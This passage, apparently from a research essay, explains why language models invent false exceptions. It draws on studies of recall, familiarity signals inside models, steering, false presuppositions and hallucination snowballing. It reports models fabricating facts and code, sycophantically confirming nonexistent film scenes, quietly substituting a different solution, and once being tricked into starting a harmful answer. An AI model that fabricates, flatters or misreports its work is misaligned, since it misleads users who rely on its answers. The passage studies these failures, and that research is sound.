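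*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why this works. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly, so the related facts evidently helped it recall the name.

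Some of the gain came from the extra steps of computation the model had before answering, regardless of the reasoning's content. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model's accuracy on one test still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. But this filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and beyond a certain length, adding more made the results worse.

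Writing out candidates is close to what a search for an exception requires, but it also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. For example, a model listing senators and their colleges can create a false exception by writing the wrong college next to a name. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the same test, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when all the checked facts were true and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second test, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Models make more errors at every stage on hard questions, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

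Models may also recall stored facts less well than they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of trivia questions and found that, by default, the models do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Developers have mostly trained models to reason about mathematics and code, and the researchers propose using reinforcement learning to train reasoning for recall too.

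None of these experiments tested a search for something that does not exist. Calderon and colleagues kept only facts whose questions had exactly one answer. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. More attempts give a model more chances to find a correct answer if there is one, but when there is no exception to find, they only give it more chances to name a false one.

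### When a more typical fact wins

A model may also have the right fact available and still give a more typical answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a set of tests designed to detect this. In one part, ScientistQA, the model is given a paragraph that fits two scientists with similar careers, followed by a fact that rules one of them out, and must choose the other. The paper's example is a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. Given a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, a model might choose Einstein because text about relativity often mentions him.

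For each of the 2,925 questions, the researchers separately asked the model about the deciding fact for each scientist. If it got both answers right, they counted it as having the facts it needed. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong scientist when given only the two names and the description, without web search.

| Model and setting | All questions | Both facts known | At least one fact not known |
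|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
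| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |

The models made fewer errors when they had the facts right, in most cases far fewer, but they still made some. DeepSeek without reasoning chose the wrong scientist on more than a third of the questions even when it had both facts right. With profiles of the two scientists in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare the scientists when given the information, and the difficulty was in recalling the right fact when it was needed.

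Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often things occur together in training text. In their theory, a prompt can activate several associations, and a common one can outweigh the one the prompt supports. The derivation assumes that the prompt does little to change the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result. Their data also rule out the simplest version of the theory, that models prefer famous names. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 made errors on 8.2% of the questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one and on 13.5% of the others, and the same pattern held for every model and setting. Perhaps models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful associations are more specific, such as one between a person and a particular award or institution.

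One of the two names in each ScientistQA question is always right, so it can't measure how often a model would invent an exception when there is none. It does show that a model can correctly answer a separate question about a person and still fail to use that fact when it has to choose a name.

A short AI-generated biography of the comedian and actor Harry Shearer contains a false property that sounds typical. Marcus discusses the biography in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* and attributes it to Google's AI Overviews. The biography was right that Shearer voices characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it called him British, although he comes from Los Angeles, and gave his *Spinal Tap* character a made-up name. If a user had asked for an exception to the claim that the main *Simpsons* voice actors are all American, calling Shearer British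 would have produced a false counter-example.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues that words for entertainers often occur near "British", so a model can call an American entertainer a "British actor". This is plausible, but he did not test it. The mistake might instead have come from the film, in which Shearer plays a member of a British band, or from a web page, since AI Overviews summarise search results.

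*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a study self-published by shubhamg in the summer of 2026, measured something similar with a question about the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In one episode, Jerry takes a lie-detector test to prove that he does not watch the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, only gives him advice. shubhamg sent models a badly typed message that correctly named Jerry. In 19 of 30 attempts (63%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that George took the test. In one chat, it also invented a plot in which George was dating a police officer called Gwen. The same model was wrong only once in 180 attempts when asked directly which character took the test, so it had learned the fact. Its successor, Opus 5, wrongly corrected the message in 2 of 30 attempts (7%).

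The author's explanation is that a model gives the version of a story that comes most easily, either because people have retold it more often or because it suits the character. The other results fit this only partly. Five well-established facts produced no errors in eight attempts, even with equally messy wording. But Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected some correct statements about the lie-detector test, and it attributed the scene to Elaine or Kramer instead of George. If a typical association caused those errors too, it was a different one, and the study had no independent way to measure which version came most easily to each model.

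The study has other limits, most of which the author reports. The 63% comes from a single question, most of the samples were small, and nearly all the data concern Anthropic's models. The author wrote the questions, and Claude models did most of the grading, with spot checks. An earlier grading program took the first name in a reply as the answer and produced false findings about ten times. In one case, it counted replies as naming the wrong character in *Django Unchained* because they included the film's title. It also marked 12 of Sonnet 5's 13 wrongful corrections as correct because it checked only for the names Jerry and George. Rereading the replies lowered the main result from 70% to 63%. The planned comparison with questions that had no tempting wrong answer never took place.

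The study offers little direct support for an explanation of the senator errors. None of the models gave a real person someone else's role, even on five questions designed to elicit this error. On obscure subjects, they sometimes combined parts of real names into made-up ones, such as "Timothy 'Clubber' Williams", but that would be an invented person rather than a real person with a false property.

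### How a search collects errors

A model can be right about almost everyone and still produce false exceptions, because a search for an exception picks out the people it is wrong about. Suppose a model checks 2,000 people for a property that none of them has, and it misremembers 1% of them as having it. The expected number of false exceptions is

2,000 × 0.01 = 20

The model was right about 99% of the people, but every exception it can name is false. If one person did have the property and the model recognised that person, it would have 21 candidates, only one of them correct, and a name picked at random would be right less than 5% of the time.

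Smaller groups and lower error rates reduce the problem but don't remove it. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false exception among N people is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ, where e is the error rate. This is about 45% for 60 people at a 1% error rate, and about 86% for 2,000 people at a 0.1% error rate.

This exhaustive search is an idealisation. There is no evidence that models check thousands of people one by one, and a model that has to begin with "yes" or "no" can't write out a list first. Real errors are also neither independent nor equally likely for everyone. A model is more likely to bring up a few names that it associates with the class or the property. It then has fewer chances to go wrong, but those names may be the ones it is most likely to be wrong about. A senator with some other connection to Pennsylvania would be both easier to recall and easier to wrongly credit with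 a degree from its university. Asking about each named person separately can expose some of these errors, but it can't supply an exception that the model failed to recall.

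## Internal signals that a name is familiar

A model that cannot recall a fitting senator can reply that it does not know. Missing knowledge and failed recall explain why the model cannot give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of declining. Researchers have traced part of that choice to signals inside the model that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

### Declining by default

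In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a name it does not recognise. They broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as sports or an unknown name. They then traced which features made a particular word in the reply more or less likely.

When the researchers gave the model "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it guessed "Pickleball". But when they asked which sport Batkin plays in the format of a chat, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The features that favour naming a sport were active here too, but others outweighed them. The researchers' account runs roughly as follows:

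1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the user asks, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. The words of the name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the model knows the name well, as it does Michael Jordan's, features specific to that person activate more general features for known people and known answers.
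4. These general features suppress the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested the account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". However, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most changes had to be far larger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

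### A familiar name without the fact

If recognising a name is enough to suppress a model's tendency to decline, the model should sometimes answer questions about a familiar person even when it lacks the necessary fact. The Anthropic researchers found an example of this without tampering with the model. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The model declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

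The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, the model declined to answer that one too. Its original answer resembles GPT-4's answer about John P. Hale, because it gives a real person a false but typical property. However, this is only one case, and the researchers picked it because the model had got it wrong.

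*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured the gap between recognition and knowledge more systematically in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The researchers asked about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Two simple measures of the models' internal activity separated the well-known names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen well-known name ranks above a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.00 is perfect.

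The smallest model separated the names about as well as the largest, but it gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 well-known athletes, while the largest did so for 19. Under more lenient marking, the figures were 6 and 33. Familiarity therefore develops well before reliable knowledge does. The models may also contain a third kind of information, because a classifier trained on their internal activity could often tell correct answers about well-known names from false ones, which the two simple measures did poorly.

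### Directions for known and unknown names

The idea that models have a general signal for familiar names came from a slightly earlier paper by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). *Do I Know This Entity?* looked for the signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

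To search the hidden states, they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given x. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the last token of each name and scored every direction by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

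score = (share of known names with a > 0) − (share of unknown names with a > 0)

They compared each direction's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and kept the direction for which that score was highest, so that it had to work for all four types of name. Reversing the subtraction gave a matching direction for unknown names. In the smaller Gemma model, the direction for known names is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the direction for unknown names is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men". The best directions were in the middle layers of the models.

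As a check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They then steered the chat versions of the models by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state (x + αd), and counted how often the models declined to answer when asked 100 questions about unknown names.

| Model | New songs that activate the "known" direction | New songs that activate the "unknown" direction | Effect of adding the "unknown" direction | Effect of adding the "known" direction |
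|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | Declined almost 100% | Declined slightly less often |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | Similar to 2B, but weaker | Similar to 2B, but weaker |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | Declined more often | No decrease |

Steering towards "unknown" worked much better than steering towards "known", though the latter could still produce a fabrication. The unmodified Gemma 2 2B declined a question about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" direction. The researchers counted only refusals, so the size of the effect on fabrications is unclear.

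One series of replies shows how sensitive the results are to the strength α. Gemma 2 2B had got all the tested facts about the player Leo Barnhorst wrong, but when asked where he was born, it answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such details. At 400, it replied that it could find no information about him, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player. The main experiments used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the size of the hidden state, so the model was operating well outside its normal range.

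Ferrando and colleagues also removed the "unknown" direction instead of adding to it. They adjusted the parameters of Gemma 2 2B so that no part of the model could write in that direction. The model then declined to answer far less often. This is better evidence that the signal matters in ordinary use, because it doesn't depend on pushing the hidden state to an extreme.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the models before chat training, but the directions they found also affected the chat models' refusals to answer. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the models developed a signal for familiar names during pretraining and came to use it through chat training.

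### Models that answer by default

Other models seem to have the opposite default and attempt an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that the training data probably contained, and events after that data ended. The model declined 147 questions, all in the last group. It answered all 153 obscure questions and got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that a cue about recent events, rather than uncertainty about the answer, triggers refusal in this model. He also searched for a distinct internal feature behind the false answers and found none, as one would expect if the model attempts an answer by default and the fact is missing.

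Kazei's steering results suggest that a model can start to decline without going on to do so. Pushing the hidden state in one direction before the first token made every reply from Qwen3-1.7B open like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about a third of these replies went on to decline. The rest gave an answer. Writing the opening words into the reply, without changing the hidden state, gave the same proportion. Gemma 2 2B went on to decline in 87% of cases after a very strong push but in only 30–40% after a weaker one. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B in the opposite direction turned most of its refusals into false answers, while answers that had been correct stayed correct. Kazei infers that the direction controls how a reply begins and does not affect the model's knowledge.

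Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a similar imbalance in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote anything:

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

The scores are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and a positive Δ means the model is likely to answer. The sign of Δ matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But it was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

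Nguyen and colleagues then identified the parts of each model that affected Δ most. The parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering that has built up. When the researchers amplified the parts that favour answering tenfold, the models almost stopped declining questions they could answer. Amplifying the parts that favour abstaining, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered.

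These findings may not contradict Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer probably comes from its post-training, since the same model guessed a sport when it was only continuing text, and other developers train their models differently. The tests also used different questions. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions were unanswerable because a passage lacked the necessary information or because no definitive answer exists, so recognising a name would not have settled whether to answer. Declining by default is therefore best seen as a finding about one model from 2024. The broader result, that models often answer despite having internal information about what they do not know, has support from several model families, though all the models were small by current standards.

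### A direction for hallucination in general

The signals described so far depend on the particular name or question, whereas a persona vector is a direction for a general trait of the model's character, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. They can strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the hidden state, or weaken it by subtracting the vector. Developers can also monitor the direction to see whether further training is changing the model's character.

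Training can make a model more likely to hallucinate even when all the training examples are true. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, explains why. A true fact that is new to a model looks much like an invention to it, so a model that learns to state many such facts may also learn, more generally, to state things it has no basis for.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended, each reworded as 20 short conversations. Another model rated 200 replies to separate questions for hallucination, from 0 to 100. The average was about 20 beforehand, and ordinary training on the new facts raised it. The paper compares two ways to reduce it. The first subtracts the hallucination vector whenever the finished model runs. The second, preventative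 steering, adds the vector only during training. If the vector already supplies the tendency to hallucinate during training, the parameters do not need to change to produce it.

Both methods returned the hallucination score to about 20. The model answered about 6% of questions on the new facts correctly before training and 93% after ordinary training. Subtracting the vector from the finished model cut this to 37%, whereas preventative steering left it at 79%. Subtraction also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

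When the researchers used preventative steering on medical training data that did not encourage hallucination, the hallucination and sycophancy scores both fell from their starting levels to nearly zero. MMLU scores barely changed, but MMLU is multiple choice, so it would not show whether the model had become too reluctant to name a real example. The two trait scores are averages of a model's ratings and don't translate into a share of false answers. The vector may well influence how readily a model invents an exception, but these experiments did not test that.

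### When the model supplies the name

In most recognition experiments, the question already contained the name, so the model could process "Michael Batkin" or "Leo Barnhorst" before it wrote anything. With the senator questions, the model has to supply the name itself.

GPT-4 had to begin with "yes" or "no", so it was committed to an exception before it wrote "Hale". Reading Hale's name in its own reply cannot have caused the "yes", although the model might already have selected him internally. Alternatively, the familiar names in the question might have had the effect that Jordan's name has. A model has learned a great deal about New Hampshire and the university, and recognising them might suppress the tendency to decline even if it can't connect the two. The experiments did not test this guess.

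Once the model has written "Hale", it processes the name like any other text. Ferrando and colleagues found that the parts of a model that retrieve facts about a name attend more to names the model knows. Recognising Hale could therefore help the model recall his real college, and GPT-4's answer did mention Bowdoin, just before the invented law school. But recognition could also keep the "can't answer" features suppressed, so nothing would prompt a retraction.

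The model may also have few chances to correct itself. In another experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers tricked it into starting a harmful answer, and it usually didn't refuse until it began a new sentence. If the same applies to facts, a model could finish a sentence about Hale's supposed degree before correcting itself.

Nguyen and colleagues count "No" as the beginning of an answer, not of an abstention. By their measure, a model that correctly denies that such a senator existed has given an answer, just like one that names Hale. Strengthening the tendency to abstain might therefore replace a false exception with "I don't know" rather than a correct "No". Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features may be more useful, since they also become active when the model disputes the premise of a question.

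Kazei's work comes closer to the search for a counter-example, because the model had to find the name itself. One of his questions was who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Rod Steiger won, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor. However, a correct name existed, and Kazei examined the hidden state before the model had written its first token, so the results can't show what effect recognising the chosen name has.

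An experiment on senators and colleges could test this directly, using a model whose hidden states researchers can inspect and change, such as Gemma 2 9B:

1. Ask the model separately where each senator studied, to find out which names it recognises and which of the relevant facts it knows. Include the partly known names that Ferrando and colleagues discarded, since many plausible exceptions may be among them.
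2. Ask whether any senator from a given state attended a given college, with a true exception in half the cases and none in the other half. Let the model choose the name.
3. Record the "known" and "unknown" directions at the end of the question, just before the name and at the last token of the name.
4. Strengthen or weaken the directions at each of these points separately, and compare the results with those for random directions of the same strength.
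5. Count false exceptions, true exceptions, denials and abstentions separately.

If familiarity with the state and the college makes the model answer, weakening the "known" direction at the end of the question should reduce false exceptions. If familiarity with the chosen senator only prevents a retraction, weakening it should have an effect only when done after the name. If every such change removes true exceptions as often as false ones, the signal affects how readily the model answers but does not help the model tell a real exception from an invented one.

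Researchers could save effort by writing a senator's name into the reply themselves, but a model may not treat an inserted name like one it wrote itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the word "bread" where it did not belong in a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and in the next turn the model described the word as an accident. When they also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the hidden states before the inserted word, the model accepted it as intended. The effect was unreliable and varied between models, but an experiment that inserts senators' names would still need to check that the model responds the same way to names it wrote itself.

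## How the question pushes the model towards an exception

Signals of familiarity help determine whether a model answers or declines, but so does the wording of the question. The wording can push a model towards a false exception at two points. First, a request such as "name an exception" takes for granted that one exists. Second, a reply that opens with "yes" has to continue with something that supports it. If there is no true exception, then

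P(false exception) = P(the reply claims there is one) × P(it names one and does not retract it, given that claim)

The request acts mainly on the first factor, and the reply's own opening acts on the second.

### Requests that assume an answer

A presupposition is an assumption built into a question. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", an example that Zhang and colleagues quote from earlier research, presupposes that some linguist did. Any name would be wrong, so a model can reply correctly only by rejecting the question. ChatGPT failed to do this when a user asked it to name Sir Francis Bacon's third child. Bacon had no children, but ChatGPT replied that she was Frances Bacon, born around 1600.

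"Name an exception" also presupposes that an exception exists. "Is there an exception?" does not, although it may still hint at one, because people rarely ask about an odd combination without a reason. The strength of the presupposition seems to matter. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes a 2024 study of health questions in which stronger presuppositions made models more likely to agree with the user's claim, even when the claim was false.

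A model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a question rests on a false presupposition. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had a false presupposition. The models' confidence in their answers distinguished these from the sound questions little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43, worse than chance, for the fifth. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with false presuppositions 0.84, so it mostly accepted both kinds.

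Some false premises are easier to spot. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle the simpler questions that misled earlier ones, so it uses questions that require connecting several facts. A model probably has enough information about the lightbulb to reject the claim that a linguist invented it, but nothing in "a senator from New Hampshire who attended Pennsylvania" looks wrong.

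### Scenes that are not in the film

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models about 1,000 highly rated films. In each conversation, they first established that the model knew the film, then asked about the model's favourite character and scene. Next they asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" In a follow-up message, they explained that they meant a scene with an explicit reference.

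The word "Hitler" occurs in the screenplay or subtitles of 11.6% of the films, but on average the models confirmed a scene mentioning him in 40.9% of the films after the first message and 53.3% after the second. A GPT model described such a scene in *Good Will Hunting*, which has none, and GPT-4.1 made up a line of dialogue about Hitler for *Fight Club*. The table shows eight of the models, and its last two columns compare their final answers with a search of the dialogue.

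| Model | Films confirmed after first message | Films confirmed after second message | Confirmed films that had a reference | Films with a reference that the model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.2% | 7.1% | 47% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | 37% | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 33.6% | 55.2% | 17% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 17% | 83% |
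| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 15% | 89% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.9% | 68.7% | 14% | 83% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 14% | 96% |

These figures imply that GPT-5 confirmed a reference in about 65% of the films that had none, compared with about 7% for Claude Opus 4. But Claude also failed to confirm most of the real references, so its lower rate may come as much from a general tendency not to confirm scenes as from better knowledge of the films. Even the correct confirmations could contain fabrications, because a model can be right that a film mentions Hitler and still make up the scene.

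The result also held for subjects other than Hitler. Only 4.5% of the films mention a dinosaur and 1.3% a time machine, yet after both messages GPT-4o confirmed a dinosaur in 64.7% of the films and a time machine in 49.0%. Claude Opus 4 confirmed them in 4.0% and 5.1%.

In a second experiment, Dutta and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same false statement. Each of five models wrote two true and two false events for every film. When asked whether each event occurred, with "yes", "no" and "I don't know" as the allowed answers, the models were right about 91–95% of the time, excluding "I don't know" replies. A user then described a model's own false events as favourite scenes in a friendly conversation. DeepSeek Reasoner went along with 64.6% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 58.7%, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5, 11.2% for Grok 4 and very few for Claude Opus 4.

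The models had rejected most of the events they accepted when asked about them directly, so ignorance of the plot doesn't explain this well. However, the two tests differed in more than whether the question presupposed the event. The direct test asked for one-word verdicts, while the other was a chat in which disagreeing meant contradicting someone's taste. Gemini and DeepSeek often praised the user's choice, which suggests that sycophancy contributed. The researchers also had no independent record of which events were false.

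GPT-5 confirmed a Hitler reference in 46.1% of the films after one message but accepted only 13.3% of the false plot events, possibly because the false events often contradicted information the model had learned. For example, Andy Dufresne cannot be recaptured in *The Shawshank Redemption* if he ends the film free in Mexico. A passing mention of Hitler would contradict very little, and a senator's extra degree is closer to that case.

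### Code for things that do not exist

Programmers also ask for things that do not exist, sometimes without knowing it. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 openly released models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Some were for an algorithm that mathematics rules out, and others were for a software package that nobody had published. For comparison, the researchers wrote 91 similar requests that could be satisfied.

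The models wrote code with no real basis in response to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the other 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. They refused only one of 1,547 requests that were possible to fulfill, so they were not refusing at random.

When a request named the nonexistent package dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models produced unfounded code for it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This is a fabricated thing rather than a false fact about a real one, but models can also put real material under a false description. Dasu and colleagues sorted the fabricated responses by behaviour:

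- In 66%, the model presented the code with no warning.
- In 19%, it warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway.
- In 13%, it quietly solved a different problem or dropped one of the requirements.
- In the remaining 1.5%, it gave placeholders, repeated text or no answer.

The substitutions most closely match GPT-4's answer about John P. Hale, a real senator offered in place of one who does not exist. Some responses in the other groups also resemble that answer. In 18% of the fabrications about nonexistent packages and features, the code used only real components, and the false part was a name or an explanation attached to the code. The percentages for behaviour are approximate because the model that assigned the labels agreed with a human on only 67% of a small sample.

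Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. The share of fabricated responses to these requests fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. For plausible but nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Models also fabricated less often when the flaw in the request was obvious. They fabricated code for 94% of requests naming a nonexistent JavaScript package, but for only 14% of those with a misspelled real package.

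Fabrication also varied with the framing of the request. Requests framed as routine work on internal documentation led to fabrication 64% of the time, compared with 44% for a "quick question" and 43% for requests from someone learning the language. The gap of about 21 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34. But each request had only one framing, so some of the gap could come from differences in the requests' content. The gap fits the idea that a model is more likely to reject a premise when the user asks a question than when the user treats the matter as settled.

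### Mammoths in December

In 2025, people found that ChatGPT often answered "yes" when asked whether mammoths were still alive in December. Most readers would take "December" to mean last December, but ChatGPT apparently interpreted it as some December in the past. One reply described December as part of the mammoths' natural environment.

ChatGPT correctly answered "no" when the question about last December named Neanderthals, steppe bison, Steller's sea cows or several other extinct animals, so confusion about dates does not explain its answer about mammoths. Mammoths may be different because many news articles reported that they survived far later than scientists had thought. A small population lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until after the Egyptian pyramids were built. When the question specified mainland mammoths, ChatGPT answered "no".

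One explanation is that the model settles on a reading that justifies the user's question. The vague date leaves room for such a reading, and the articles about Wrangel Island make "mammoths were still alive" a familiar statement. Once the reply has begun with "yes", the rest of it has to support that answer. ChatGPT showed both steps when asked whether the usual English title of a Chekhov story is "The Lady with the Purple Dog" or "The Lady with the Mauve Dog". The real title mentions no colour, but ChatGPT chose purple and explained that translators prefer it because it sounds more natural.

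It may be possible to explain the evidence without assuming that the model searches for a justifying reading. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a false premise strengthens a learned association between words in the prompt and a wrong answer. In its example, mentioning *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. "Mammoths" and "still alive" could work the same way, without the model comparing readings. Both accounts predict that adding "mainland" should help, so the mammoth replies can't be used to tell which is right.

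These were informal tests with a few hand-picked questions. Most of the replies probably came from GPT-4, although the free version of ChatGPT sometimes switched to GPT-5 without notice. GPT-5 got nearly all the same questions right.

### After the first word

The snowballing experiments by Zhang and colleagues are the main evidence for the second pressure. They are now a historical result, since they tested GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. Each of the three sets has 500 questions:

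- The number questions ask whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All of them are, so a wrong answer needs a false factor.
- The senator questions have no true exception, so a wrong answer needs a false senator.
- The flight questions list 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and ask whether a route connects two of them. None does, so a wrong answer needs a flight that is not on the list.

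GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer. Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. They call the claim "snowballed" if the model then rejects it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor.

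| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False claims the model later rejected | Wrong answers with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 30.6% | 64.1% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

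On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues report 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator questions, but their counts (98 out of 153) give 64.1%, which would lower ChatGPT's average to about 66%. In the version published in 2024, they added Llama 2 70B and report that it rejected 94%.

Their explanation starts with the habit of answering first and explaining afterwards, which models learn from human writing. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so if its first word is "yes" or "no", it has produced the answer in a single step. Theoretical work suggests that one step is not enough to test whether a large number is prime or to find a route. No such proof covers the question about senators, although searching backwards from a college to a person is hard for other reasons. After the first word, the model continues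 as it learned to from genuine text, in which people who write "yes" usually have a reason and go on to give it.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reverses this order, and both models then made no errors on the senators. They still made some on the other two sets, but GPT-4 recognised its false claim afterwards in 55 of 58 cases. Drawing words more randomly barely changed the results. At the most random setting tested, GPT-4 was wrong on 84.6% of the senator questions, compared with 87.0% before. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect persists under beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares their overall probability, so that a poor first word need not decide the outcome.

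GPT-4's 87% is the closest thing to a measured rate of false exceptions, but it may partly reflect a general tendency to claim that something exists. The wrong answer makes such a claim in all three sets of questions, whether about a factor, a senator or a route. The researchers chose the questions this way so that every error would contain a claim they could check. GPT-4 did not simply favour "yes", because its errors on the primes were all "no". But without questions where something does exist, nobody can tell from these results whether it was responding to the details of each question or just following that general tendency.

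### A gap in knowledge or a failed search

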